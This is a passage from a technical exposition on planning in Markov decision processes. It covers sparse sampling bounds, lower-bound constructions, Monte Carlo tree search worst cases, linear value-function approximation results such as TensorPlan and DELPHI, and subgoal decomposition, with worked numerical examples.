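2. For each of the k actions, call the simulator C times from s. This gives the reward R(s,a) and C next states, s₁ to s_C.
3. Run the same procedure on each next state with h − 1 steps left.
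4. Average the results to get Q̂ₕ(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ (1/C) Σ V̂ₕ₋₁(sᵢ).
5. Return the largest of these as V̂ₕ(s).

The agent starts this procedure from its current state with h = H and takes the action with the largest Q̂. Once it sees its new state, it discards the tree and builds a new one.

Suppose the parcel robot is in the hall and plans with C = 5 and H = 2. If four of the five draws for driving end in the storeroom, the estimate for driving is −1 + 0.9 × 40/5 = 6.2, which is the true value. With three the estimate would be 4.4, and with one it would be 0.8, which still beats waiting. The robot makes the wrong choice only if all five draws are slips, which has a probability of 1 in 3,125.

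The robot keeps no values from one decision to the next. If someone takes the parcel away and the simulator reflects this, the storeroom is worth nothing in the next tree. But each state in the tree has kC successors, so the running time is of order (kC)^H.

### Why the number of states drops out

A planner that works from a table needs the probability of every next state, but sparse sampling needs only the average value of the next states, which it estimates from simulator draws. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the number of draws and the range of the values, not on how many different states the simulator could return, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll barely depends on the size of the country.

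No value can exceed V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) in size. Kearns and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the average of C draws is off by more than λ with probability at most e^(−λ²C/V_max²). Each level of the tree adds an error of this kind to the errors from the level below, and discounting shrinks the total. If αₙ bounds the error n levels above the leaves, then

αₙ₊₁ = γ(λ + αₙ), with α₀ = V_max.

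At the root the error is at most λ/(1 − γ) + γ^H V_max. The agent also runs the procedure again at every real step, and its slightly wrong choices can add up to another factor of 1/(1 − γ). To keep the total loss within ε, Kearns and colleagues choose

λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4,

H = log_γ(λ/V_max), rounded up, and

C = (V_max²/λ²) [2H ln(kHV_max²/λ²) + ln(R_max/λ)].

None of these formulas depends on the number of states. C depends on the horizon because all the estimates in the tree must be accurate at once, and a deeper tree has more estimates.

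The theorem allows infinitely many states, so in principle it also covers planning over belief states. The agent simulates the next belief by drawing a state, an outcome and a signal, then applying Bayes' rule.

For fixed γ, ε, R_max and k, the number of simulator calls does not depend on the number of variables in a compact description. This is consistent with the hardness theorems for compact descriptions, because their proofs require a horizon that grows with the problem, and a fixed discount bounds the effective horizon.

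### How large the guarantee is

The constant can be enormous. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, R_max = 1 and two actions, V_max is 10 and λ is 0.00025. The depth is log₀.₉(0.000025) = 100.6, rounded up to 101. V_max²/λ² is 1.6 × 10^9 and the bracket in the formula for C is about 5,362, so C is about 8.6 × 10^12. Each state in the tree therefore has about 1.7 × 10^13 successors, and raising that to the power of 101 gives about 10^1337 operations. At a billion simulator calls per second, the first level alone would take nearly five hours.

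With these settings, the sparse-sampling bound is lower than the H × k × |S|² multiplications of Bellman's recurrence only if there are more than about 10^667 states, roughly the number of ways to set 2,200 on-off switches. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of states in Go at about 10^170. It also gives a best possible rate of order |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²) calls for planners that may sample every state-action pair, or about a billion calls for 1,000 states, ten actions and the same γ and ε.

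Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the work. They suggest drawing fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors matter less. They report that drawing γ^(2i)C samples per action at depth i reduces the running time to about its square root. In the worked example it falls less, to about 10^875, because the square root applies only to the main factor in C. They also suggest merging copies of the same state at the same depth. If actions have fixed results, the tree then has only k^H paths, or about 2.5 × 10^30 in the example. A planner could also replace the zeros at the leaves with stored estimates of future reward.

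In practice, an agent would use much smaller values of C and H and give up the guarantee. With two actions, even ten draws per action over ten steps take about 10^13 simulator calls.

### A reward hidden in a tree

Kearns and colleagues also proved that no planner that can only call the simulator can avoid exponential growth with the horizon. One hard case is a binary tree in which the agent goes left or right at each step and each move is deterministic. One leaf, picked at random, has a reward of R_max = 1, and every other reward is zero.

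The planner may call the simulator on any state, including the leaves. A call above the leaves always returns zero, so it gives no information about where the reward is. A call on a leaf either finds the reward or rules out that one leaf. With L levels there are 2^L leaves, so after n calls the planner has found the reward with probability at most n/2^L. It needs at least 2^(L−1) calls for an even chance. Until it finds the reward, all the leaves it hasn't tried are equally likely to hold it, and the planner can only guess which way to turn.

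The reward is worth γ^L at the root, so it matters as long as γ^L is larger than ε. Kearns and colleagues therefore set L to log_γ ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 21.9, which gives a bound of about 2^22, or roughly 4 million calls. This figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude. In a tree with exactly 22 levels, the reward would be worth 0.098 at the root, which is slightly below ε and can be ignored. When the reward is worth only slightly more than ε, an agent can guess some turns and still do well enough. For fixed γ, these effects reduce the number of calls by at most a constant factor.

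The argument counts simulator calls rather than computing time, so it needs no assumption about whether P equals NP. It does assume that the planner can't read the simulator's code, which might reveal the leaf at once. It also assumes that there are no clues along the way. If a small reward marked each correct turn, two calls per level would be enough.

The gap between the two bounds, 4 million and 10^1337, widens as ε shrinks. Halving ε to 0.05 multiplies the lower bound by about 96 but raises the upper bound to 10^1500. For fixed γ, the lower bound is polynomial in 1/ε, while sparse sampling takes time (1/ε)^O(log(1/ε)). Kearns and colleagues left open whether any algorithm runs in time polynomial in 1/ε.

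### Narrowing the gap

Planning can take far fewer simulator calls when each action has only a few possible results. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2020), in *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity*, proved that if an action never has more than B possible next states, a version of sparse sampling needs on the order of H⁵(Bk)^H/ε² calls. However many times the planner samples an action, it finds at most B different states, so a smaller ε means more draws at each state but not more branches. With B = 2, two actions and γ = 0.9, choosing one action within 0.1 of the best takes about 5 × 10^45 calls, leaving out constant factors. That is far fewer than 10^1337 but still too many to carry out.

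Jonsson and colleagues' algorithm, MDP-GapE, also uses the gaps between actions, meaning how much worse each first action is than the best one. It stops sampling once it can tell the actions apart. The number of simulator calls needed to rule out an action is inversely proportional to the square of its gap, so an action that is worse by 0.5 takes 1/25 as many calls as one that is worse by 0.1. But the bound still has a factor of (Bk)^(H−1), so it grows exponentially with the horizon even when the gaps are large.

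Changing the objective can remove the dependence of the exponent on γ. In entropy-regularised planning, the agent earns a bonus for choosing its actions at random, with a weight τ. The maximum in Bellman's recurrence then becomes a smooth function,

V(s) = τ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ),

where the sum runs over the actions. Grill, Domingues and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games*, describe an algorithm called SmoothCruiser, which dates from 2019 and needs about 1/ε⁴ calls, up to logarithmic factors.

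SmoothCruiser first estimates the value of every action with an error of about √ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε draws instead of 1/ε². Near that estimate, the smooth function is almost a straight line, and treating it as one adds an error of order (√ε)² = ε. The line's slopes are positive and add up to 1, so the algorithm uses them as probabilities to pick one action at random and examines only that action more precisely. Each rough estimate depends on rougher ones at the level below, so the number of calls multiplies across levels as 1/ε × 1/ε^(1/2) × 1/ε^(1/4) and so on, and the product never exceeds 1/ε². SmoothCruiser needs about 1/ε² estimates at the root, each requiring up to 1/ε² calls, so the total is on the order of 1/ε⁴.

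SmoothCruiser's bound is below the lower bound of Kearns and colleagues when ε is small and γ is close to 1, but SmoothCruiser estimates a different quantity, the regularised value, which includes a bonus for random choices. An agent with this bonus rarely follows one exact path, so a leaf hidden deep in the tree has little effect on the regularised value.

The regularised value can differ from the ordinary one by as much as τ ln k/(1 − γ). With two actions and γ = 0.9, keeping the difference below 0.1 requires a τ of at most about 0.014. SmoothCruiser can use the straight-line method only at accuracies finer than (1 − √γ)τ/k, or about 0.0004 here. At any coarser accuracy it runs ordinary sparse sampling, so smoothing does not reduce the computation in the worked example. Grill and colleagues call the algorithm impractical in most situations. They knew of no algorithm with a polynomial guarantee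 for the ordinary problem.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on bad actions as on good ones. Monte Carlo tree search instead simulates one trajectory at a time and returns more often to branches that have done well. In a version called UCT, each branch gets the score

X + √(2 ln p / n),

where X is the average reward from that branch so far, n is the number of visits to it and p is the number of visits to its parent. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. At each state, the search follows the branch with the highest score.

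UCT works well in many applications, but its worst case is far worse than exhaustive search. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows this with a chain of D decisions, at each of which the agent can leave or continue. With D = 25, leaving at the first decision gives a reward of 0.96, leaving at the second gives 0.92, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing to the end gives 1. Until the agent reaches the end, continuing yields only smaller rewards than leaving earlier, so UCT leaves early nearly every time. It will eventually reach the end, but the number of trajectories it needs is a tower of exponentials whose height grows in proportion to D.

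Coquelin and Munos also analysed a variant with a larger exploration term, for which the number of trajectories needed to find the reward of 1 is doubly exponential. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the original proof and gave new figures. With D = 25, the variant needs more than 10^100 trajectories, while a breadth-first search of the whole tree takes about 34 million steps. Applying the paper's underlying inequality one level at a time confirms that the number is above 10^100, although the paper's simplified formula gives only 65,536 for a tree this shallow.

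Orseau and Munos proved a similar result for the search rule in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs. They assume the program gives both actions equal weight in advance and judges positions only by the average reward so far. A trained program does neither, so the result shows how the search rule can behave without good learned estimates. A program could also escape this trap by never revisiting a finished branch.

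The trap works because a branch's score is not a true upper limit on its value. The average includes the results of poor choices the search made further down, and the exploration term doesn't fully compensate for them. Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer method that scores each leaf separately and gives every other state the highest leaf score below it. In the worst case, the total reward this method loses while searching grows roughly in proportion to 2^D. This is no longer doubly exponential, but the method can still take exponential time, as every planner must on the hidden-leaf tree.

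### Sharing sampled futures

Both kinds of search draw separate future states for every branch, so the tree multiplies in size at each level. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) avoids this by drawing one set of C states for each future step and using it for every decision at the step before. To look T steps ahead, the planner draws TC states instead of (kC)^T.

The shared states come from a proposal distribution q, so they don't have the right probabilities for any particular action. The planner corrects for this by giving each shared state sⱼ the weight ρⱼ = P(sⱼ|s,a)/q(sⱼ) and computing

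Q̂(s,a) = Σ ρⱼ [r(s,a,sⱼ) + γV̂(sⱼ)] / Σ ρⱼ,

where r(s,a,sⱼ) is the reward for moving from s to sⱼ under a. A state that is twice as likely under the action as under q counts twice as much as one that is equally likely under both.

The main guarantee has four conditions:

- The weights never exceed a fixed number d, for any state, action or step.
- The planner can compute the probabilities, or densities for continuous states, that go into the weights.
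- There are finitely many actions, and the planner considers all of them at each sampled state.
- The values at the last step are exact.

The planner then finds a first action within ε of the best using on the order of R_max²d²T⁵/ε² draws, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10, T = 44, two actions, R_max = 1, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the explicit formula gives about 2 × 10^15 draws. Combining every decision with every shared state takes about 2 × 10^29 further operations, so this guarantee is also far from practical. But if d stays the same, doubling the horizon multiplies the number of draws by about 32, whereas it squares the size of a tree.

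Lev-Yehudi and Indelman extend the guarantee to continuous actions if the planner has some chance of sampling an action near the best one and values change smoothly with the action. For simulators whose moves have no density, they slightly blur the possible next states, which also requires values to change smoothly between nearby states.

The hidden-leaf tree violates the first condition. Each action leads to one particular child with probability 1, and there are 2^t possible states after t steps. Whatever q is, at least one of these states has a proposal probability of 2^(−t) or less, so the weight for the action leading to it is at least 2^t, and the bound on draws becomes exponential. Different decisions never lead to the same state, so they can't share samples. If the planner draws 1,000 of the roughly 2 million states at depth 21 uniformly, the probability that a given child is among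 them is about 1 in 2,100. Blurring doesn't help, because the value of one leaf is unrelated to the values of its neighbours.

Lev-Yehudi and Indelman give a simple case in which the weights stay manageable. If each step moves the agent a limited distance with bounded density, and q is uniform over everywhere it could have reached, then d grows at most as T^m, where m is the number of dimensions of the state. The number of draws is then of order T^(5+2m), or T^21 for an eight-dimensional state. Unlike in sparse sampling, the number of draws therefore depends on the size of the state space, through the exponent. A proposal that concentrates on useful states could need far fewer draws.

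They tested the planner on three control tasks. In the first, it steers a point with an eight-dimensional state towards a target while a rotating frame pushes it off course. In the second, it lands a spacecraft. They compared it with two tree-search planners, DPW and VPW, which add new actions and next states to the tree gradually. The table shows results over 100 runs, with margins of two standard errors:

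| Task | Planner | Seconds per decision | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, strongest rotation | Graph Sparse Sampling | 0.66 | 37.3 ± 2.3 |
| Steering, strongest rotation | DPW | 0.36 | 38.1 ± 2.2 |
| Steering, strongest rotation | VPW | 0.36 | 36.4 ± 2.6 |
| Lunar lander | Graph Sparse Sampling | 0.05 | 78.6 ± 0.2 |
| Lunar lander | DPW | 0.02 | 73.6 ± 0.4 |
| Lunar lander | VPW | 0.02 | 74.4 ± 0.7 |

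The three planners tied on the steering task, and all did far better than a simple feedback controller, which scored 4.3. On the lander, Graph Sparse Sampling was clearly ahead, and giving the tree planners a full second per decision lowered their scores to about 69 and 70. With its smallest budget, however, Graph Sparse Sampling averaged only 30.8 and failed to land in four of the 100 runs.

The third task is to move a two-jointed arm to a target, with no randomness. The built-in controller left the fingertip 0.159 from the target on average. The planner reduced this to 0.052 with its largest budget, which took 5.7 seconds per decision. There was no tree planner for comparison.

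Hardware explains part of the advantage. Graph Sparse Sampling ran on a graphics processor, which can handle a whole layer of states at once, while the tree planners ran on an ordinary processor. On the lander task, Graph Sparse Sampling sampled about 12 million states in 0.05 seconds, and VPW sampled at most 280,000 in 0.04 seconds.

The experiments also don't measure how the required work grows with the horizon, as Lev-Yehudi and Indelman acknowledge, so they don't test the polynomial bound. In all three tasks, the planner used a hand-written controller to suggest actions and to estimate the reward beyond its last step.

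## Planning with a stored estimate of future reward

A planner that assigns zero future reward to the leaves of its search tree has to search until discounting makes the reward beyond them negligible. A planner that uses a stored estimate of the future reward from each leaf can stop sooner, and how much sooner depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

### How much search an estimate saves

Let V̂ be a stored estimate that differs from V* by at most e in every state. At every real step, a planner searches n levels deep, uses V̂ at the leaves and takes the action that comes out best. Compared with the best policy, it loses at most

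2γⁿe / (1 − γ).

The proof has four steps:

1. One pass of Bellman's recurrence reduces the largest error to at most γ times its size. Averages and maxima can't increase the error, and discounting multiplies it by γ.
2. Searching n levels leads to the same choice as looking one step ahead with values that have already been through n − 1 passes, as *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. Those values are wrong by at most γⁿ⁻¹e, so the planner's estimate of Q*(s,a) is wrong by at most γⁿe.
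3. The planner may underestimate the best action by γⁿe and overestimate another by the same amount. The action it picks is therefore worse than the best one by at most 2γⁿe.
4. It can lose this much at every real step, and the discounted losses add up to at most 2γⁿe(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the bound.

If γ is 0.9 and no reward exceeds 1 in size, no value exceeds 10, so zeros at the leaves are wrong by at most 10. The table shows how deep the planner must search to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, and how many paths the tree then has if there are two actions with fixed results:

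| Largest error at the leaves | Levels needed | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (zeros) | 73 | 9 × 10^21 |
| 1 | 51 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 537 million |
| 0.01 | 7 | 128 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 2 |

Each tenfold gain in the value function's accuracy shortens the search by about 22 levels, which divides the number of paths by about 4 million. With γ at 0.99, the same gain shortens it by about 229 levels. With a perfect value function, searching one step ahead is always enough. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a similar bound that also allows for an inaccurate simulator and an imperfect search.

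Search can also correct stored values that are out of date. Suppose someone takes the parcel away, and the robot's simulator reflects this but its stored values are still 10 for the storeroom and 7.56 for the hall. If the robot looks one step ahead from the hall, driving appears worth 7.56 and waiting 6.80, so it drives to an empty storeroom. If it looks two steps ahead, driving still has the higher value, 6.84 against 6.80. At three steps, waiting is higher, 6.16 against 6.06, so the robot stays in the hall. A deeper search discounts the stored 10 more heavily, until it no longer justifies the −1 for driving. This correction works because the robot treats the 10 as a prediction of later reward rather than a reward for arriving.

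### A short formula for the value

No table can hold a separate estimate for each of 10^30 states, so an agent in a large world has to store a formula. The simplest kind is linear. Each state and action has a list of d known numbers, called features, and

Q*(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a),

where the φ's are the features and the θ's are unknown coefficients that are the same everywhere. Researchers then call Q* linearly realisable. An agent that knows the d coefficients can compute every action's value and needs no search at all.

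If a planner could look up Q* for d suitable state-action pairs, it could solve for the coefficients by ordinary algebra. But a simulator returns rewards rather than values of Q*, and the value of a state may depend on rewards many steps away.

Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021), in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*, give a simple example of how much this matters. A state is a list of, say, 30 coordinates, each −1, 0 or 1, and an action changes one coordinate by 1 or leaves the state alone. Every step has a reward of −1, except resting at a hidden target t whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. There is no deadline or discount, so the value of a state is minus its distance from the target:

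V*(s) = −30 + s₁t₁ + … + s₃₀t₃₀.

The only unknown coefficients are the 30 coordinates of the target. But every simulator call returns −1 until the planner finds the target, which could be any of about 1.07 billion corners. The planner needs about 537 million calls for an even chance of finding it.

This formula would not hold with a fixed horizon, because with one step left, nearly every state has the same value, however far it is from the target. Hiding the coefficients in a fixed-horizon problem therefore takes a more elaborate construction.

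### Hiding the best action among many

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, found such a construction. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that Q* is linear in d features, and that the planner knows all the features and can call the simulator on any state. A planner that always comes within 9/128 (about 0.07) of the best expected reward then needs, in the worst case, at least

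min( e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H) )

simulator calls, where Ω leaves out constant factors. The number is exponential in the number of features or in the horizon, whichever gives the smaller figure.

The construction gives each action a direction, which is a unit vector of d − 1 numbers. The overlap of two directions is their inner product, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. At most d − 1 directions can all be perpendicular to each other, but about e^((d−1)/200) directions can fit if overlaps of up to 1/5 are allowed. With 5,000 features, that is about 72 billion actions.

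One of these actions, a*, is best in every state, and the hidden coefficients point in its direction. Playing a* gives an immediate reward and ends the episode. Repeating an earlier action also ends the episode, but with no reward. Any other action leads one level deeper into a tree, with no reward. At the last level, any unplayed action other than a* gives a reward of 1 with a tiny probability and otherwise 0.

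With a horizon of 30, playing a* at the first step earns about 0.53. Any other first action is worth at most 0.27, even if the agent plays a* next. The rewards for a* roughly halve with each further level, and at the bottom the other actions give a reward with a probability of at most 1 in 3.2 billion. The features are scaled to make the linear formula give the right values whichever action is a*, so they don't reveal a*.

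A planner can therefore identify a* only by trying it or by collecting the extremely rare rewards at the bottom. By the proof of Weisz and colleagues, a planner needs at least about 260 million simulator calls on average in this example. Each extra step of horizon doubles this minimum until the horizon reaches about 34 steps, after which the number of actions determines the minimum.

A planner could also fit the coefficients at the last level, where values are just expected rewards, and work backwards. But each level can multiply the error by 2 + √(2d), where d is the number of features, so with 50 features the error can grow 12-fold per level. Weisz and colleagues show that on the order of H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/δ² calls are enough for this method to keep the loss within δ, a number that is again exponential in the horizon H.

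The random rewards at the bottom are essential, because if they were fixed, one call could reveal even a very small difference. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that when moves and rewards are both deterministic, an agent can learn to act optimally after at most d suboptimal episodes.

Few real agents choose among 72 billion actions, but an exponential bound also holds with far fewer. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, proved that the number of calls can be exponential in the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H, even when the number of actions is only about that large. This exponent grows slowly. Leaving out constants, it is 10 for 10,000 features (d) and 100 steps (H), and 2^10 is only about 1,000. The theorem rules out a polynomial guarantee, but its bound is weak for problems of that size.

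### When few simulator calls are enough

Planning becomes much easier if the values of every policy, not just the best one, are linear in the features. A planner can measure the value of a fixed policy by following it in the simulator and adding up the rewards. It does this from a small set of well-chosen state-action pairs, about 630 for 100 features, and fits the coefficients to the results. It then switches to the policy that looks best under the fitted values and repeats the process. Weisz and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2020 showing that such methods need only polynomially many simulator calls and polynomial time.

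Even if the features represent every policy's values only to within ε, the planner can guarantee a loss of order √d × ε. Guaranteeing a loss of order ε again requires an exponential number of calls.

If only V* is linear, a small number of actions is enough to keep the number of calls polynomial. The 2021 paper with the hidden-target example proves this with an algorithm called TensorPlan:

1. Keep the set of all coefficient lists that earlier tests have not ruled out.
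2. Pick the list that predicts the highest value from the starting state.
3. Simulate episodes. In each state, look for an action whose reward plus the predicted value of the next state equals the predicted value of the current one, and take it.
4. If no action passes, rule out every list that fails the same test in that state, and return to step 2.

If enough episodes run without a failure, the agent earns about as much reward as its chosen list of coefficients predicts. That list predicts the most reward of any left in the set, which still includes the true coefficients, so the agent does about as well as the best policy.

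Without noise, there can be at most (d + 1)^A failures, where d is the number of features and A is the number of actions. A list passes the test in a state if at least one of A linear equations holds, which means that the product of A linear expressions is zero. Multiplying out that product gives a single linear equation in (d + 1)^A unknowns, each a product of coefficients. Every failure adds an equation that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so there can't be more failures than unknowns. For ten features, the limit is 121 failures with two actions and about 26 billion with ten.

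If B is the largest possible length of the coefficient list and δ the allowed loss, Weisz and colleagues prove that TensorPlan needs at most

(d^A A⁴B²/δ²) × (H⁵B²d/δ² + d^A A H^(4(A+1)) 12^(2A)/δ^(2A))

simulator calls per episode, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of actions this is polynomial in d, H and 1/δ. But with ten features, two actions, ten steps, B = 1 and δ = 0.1, it comes to about 7 × 10^27. If moves were deterministic, a full search of the same ten steps would have only 1,024 paths.

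### Few calls but long calculations

The number of simulator calls doesn't include the computing a planner does between them. TensorPlan's second step has to find the most optimistic list in a set defined by complicated equations, and the TensorPlan paper leaves open whether any method could avoid a long calculation.

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved that no algorithm can solve these planning problems in polynomial time in general unless NP equals RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm is right with high probability when the answer is yes and always right when it is no. The theorem holds even if V* and Q* are both linear, moves are deterministic and there are only two actions. TensorPlan needs only polynomially many simulator calls for these problems, so the difficulty is entirely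 computational.

The simplest version of the proof uses three actions and a logical formula with at most one satisfying assignment. Each state is an assignment of true or false to the v variables. The agent sees a clause that the assignment does not satisfy and must flip one of the clause's three variables. At least one of them has a different value in the solution, so some action always brings the agent closer. The agent gets a large reward for reaching the solution, but if it runs out of time it gets a reward so rarely that a polynomial-time planner will almost certainly never receive one.

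If true is written as 1 and false as −1, the number of variables in an assignment w that differ from the solution w* is

(v − w₁w₁* − … − w_vw_v*) / 2,

which is linear in w. The rewards are chosen so that the value of a state depends on this distance in a way that stays linear in a polynomial number of features. The unknown coefficients are built from w* itself. The short formula for the value function exists, but finding it amounts to solving the logical problem.

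*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) raised the lower bound on running time to roughly exp(min(d, H)^(1/4)). The best known algorithm takes roughly exp(min(d, √H)). The lower bound assumes a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the 3-SAT algorithm described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* rules out that version too. Even so, a planner that ran in time exp(d^(1/5)) would solve 3-SAT with v variables in time exponential in about v^(4/5). For large v, this is far less time than even that algorithm takes.

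Requiring more policies to have linear values doesn't necessarily make planning easier. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) considers a large class of policies that pick the action with the highest score under some linear formula. Finding a policy whose value is within 0.05 of the best in this class is NP-hard, even if the values of all policies in the class are linear in known features and the planner has a simulator.

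An agent that learns by acting has the further problem that it can't return to a state at will to measure it again. Two papers from 2026 give polynomial-time algorithms for this case when moves are deterministic, though rewards and starting states may be random. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) assumes that every policy's values are linear. Its algorithm stops changing its policy in states where it already has enough data, so the rewards it recorded earlier remain valid measurements of its current policy. With d features and H steps per episode, its total loss over T episodes grows as √(d²H⁶T), up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, with ten features and ten steps, the average loss per episode falls to 0.1 after about 10 billion episodes.

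*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) instead assumes that one pass of Bellman's recurrence turns any linear function of the features into another linear function. Ke and colleagues point out that adding a feature can break this condition. When moves are random, no known algorithm that learns by acting runs in polynomial time under either assumption alone, unless the number of actions is small.

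### Asking an expert

A planner can find the coefficients far more efficiently if it can ask an expert which action to take in a state. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies a planner that can do this and can also return to the state it has just left. The expert's value function is linear in the features, and the planner aims to do about as well as the expert.

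The algorithm DELPHI guesses and tests coefficients in much the same way as TensorPlan. In TensorPlan, a failed test shows only that at least one of A equations must hold. DELPHI then queries the expert, whose answer identifies an equation that holds. Each answer adds one linear equation in the coefficients. Without noise, d + 1 answers are enough for d features, regardless of the number of actions or the length of the horizon.

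DELPHI also runs in polynomial time. It needs on the order of d²H⁵AB⁴/ε⁴ simulated steps to come within ε of the expert. With the numbers used for TensorPlan, this is about 2 × 10^11 steps, compared with TensorPlan's 7 × 10^27. Amortila and colleagues proved that any planner limited to polynomially many simulated steps needs answers to at least about √d questions.

The planner may not see any rewards, as when a small language model learns to imitate a larger one. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that such a learner can still match the expert it imitates, even without being able to represent the expert's policy, if it can represent the expert's value function and can query the expert for its action in states the learner reaches.

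Recorded demonstrations are not enough under the same assumption. They cover only states that the expert visited, and a learner that aims to match the expert's reward may reach other states. In simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues trained learners with narrower neural networks than the expert's. Their interactive method did better than one that copied recorded actions, one that copied actions interactively and one that learned values from recordings. Its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

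An agent that plans with stored estimates of future reward relies on work done earlier, either in its own training or by whoever supplied the knowledge. AlphaZero learned its estimates by playing against itself, and Kane and colleagues report that its training took 13 days on 5,000 specialised processors, or about 178 processor-years. It could then use those estimates in every later game. An agent that will make many decisions in the same world has good reason to do this work once instead of searching deeply each time. Even when a short formula for the values exists, finding it may take more computation than any agent has available.

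## Dividing a long task at subgoals

An agent can also reduce its search by splitting a long task at subgoals and planning each stretch separately. Suppose it has three actions with fixed results and must plan 20 steps. There are 3^20 action sequences, or about 3.5 billion. If the agent already knows where it should be after 5, 10 and 15 steps, it can plan four stretches of five steps instead. Each stretch has 3^5 = 243 sequences, so the agent has only 4 × 243 = 972 sequences to search.

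Usually the agent doesn't know the right subgoals in advance, but it can consider several candidates for each. With 10 candidates at each of the three boundaries, it runs one search from the start and one from each of the 30 candidates. Each search tries all 243 sequences and records the best way to reach each candidate at the next boundary. The 31 searches cover 7,533 sequences and produce at most 220 links between candidates. The agent then uses a small shortest-path calculation to pick the best of the 1,000 possible chains.

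If the stretches between subgoals stay five steps long, the work grows only in proportion to the horizon. With three actions available at each step, a 40-step task has about 1.2 × 10^19 action sequences. With 10 candidate subgoals at each of the seven boundaries, a planner needs 71 short searches, one from the start and one from each candidate, and these cover 17,253 sequences in total.

### When division loses nothing

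Division finds the best plan if two conditions hold. The first is that some optimal plan passes through a candidate at every boundary. If d*(s,g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g, then for any subgoal w,

d*(s,g) ≤ d*(s,w) + d*(w,g).

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transitive RL* that when a subgoal w lies on a shortest path, the distance from the start to w plus the distance from w to the goal equals the shortest distance from start to goal. Otherwise, the agent takes a detour by going through w. If the goal is 20 steps away but the best candidate subgoal is 12 steps from the start and 11 from the goal, dividing the task there adds three steps.

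The second condition is that nothing the agent did before a subgoal affects what follows, unless the subgoal's description includes it. An example adapted from *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) shows how dividing a task can mislead when this condition fails. An agent moves along a corridor for 20 steps, whatever it does. At each step it can be greedy, for a reward of 1, or patient, for a reward of 0. If it has ever been greedy, it loses 100 at the end.

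Suppose the subgoals specify only the agent's position after 5, 10 and 15 steps. Every plan passes through them, so the first condition holds. In each of the first three stretches, greed earns 5 and patience earns nothing, so the agent chooses greed and ends with at most −80, whereas a patient agent ends with 0. If each subgoal also includes whether the agent has been greedy so far, there are two candidate subgoals at each boundary, and dividing the task yields the patient plan.

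A method that learns from short recordings can miss this kind of effect completely. In another of Nidadala and Guthi's examples, the first action determines whether the final reward is 1 or 0, but everything in between looks the same either way. If no recorded stretch contains both the first action and the outcome, no amount of data can show which action is better.

If every state is a candidate subgoal, both conditions hold automatically, and repeated halving becomes the doubling method that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis used for planning with deterministic moves. Like that method, dividing a task at subgoals can miss the best plan when moves are random.

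### Reachability, cost and worth

An agent could store three things about a subgoal: whether it can be reached, how far away it is, and how useful being there is for the rest of the task. The short searches need to find only the first two. The shortest-path calculation then works out the third from the final goal.

Suppose a robot is 5 steps from a lift and 8 steps from some stairs. Each step has a reward of −1, and fetching a parcel has a reward of 20, with no discount. If the parcel is 9 steps from the lift and 2 from the stairs, the lift is worth 11 and the stairs 18. After subtracting the steps needed to get there, the lift route totals 6 and the stairs route 10, so the robot should take the stairs. If the next parcel is 3 steps from the lift and 12 from the stairs, the lift is worth 17 and the stairs 8. The totals are then 12 and 0, so the robot should take the lift. The robot's distances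 to the lift and the stairs are the same in both cases.

A robot that stored the costs could recompute the value of the lift and stairs for each new parcel with a few additions, whereas it would have to relearn that value each time if it stored only the value itself.

Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, built a learning agent that keeps these quantities apart. For every pair of neighbouring subgoals g and g′, it stores the discounted reward r(g,g′) collected on the way and the discounted probability Γ(g,g′) of getting there. It then computes the worth of each subgoal from

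v(g) = max over g′ of [ r(g,g′) + Γ(g,g′) v(g′) ].

This is Bellman's recurrence with subgoals as states. In PinBall, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, the ball's position and velocity are continuous, but the planning problem has only nine subgoals.

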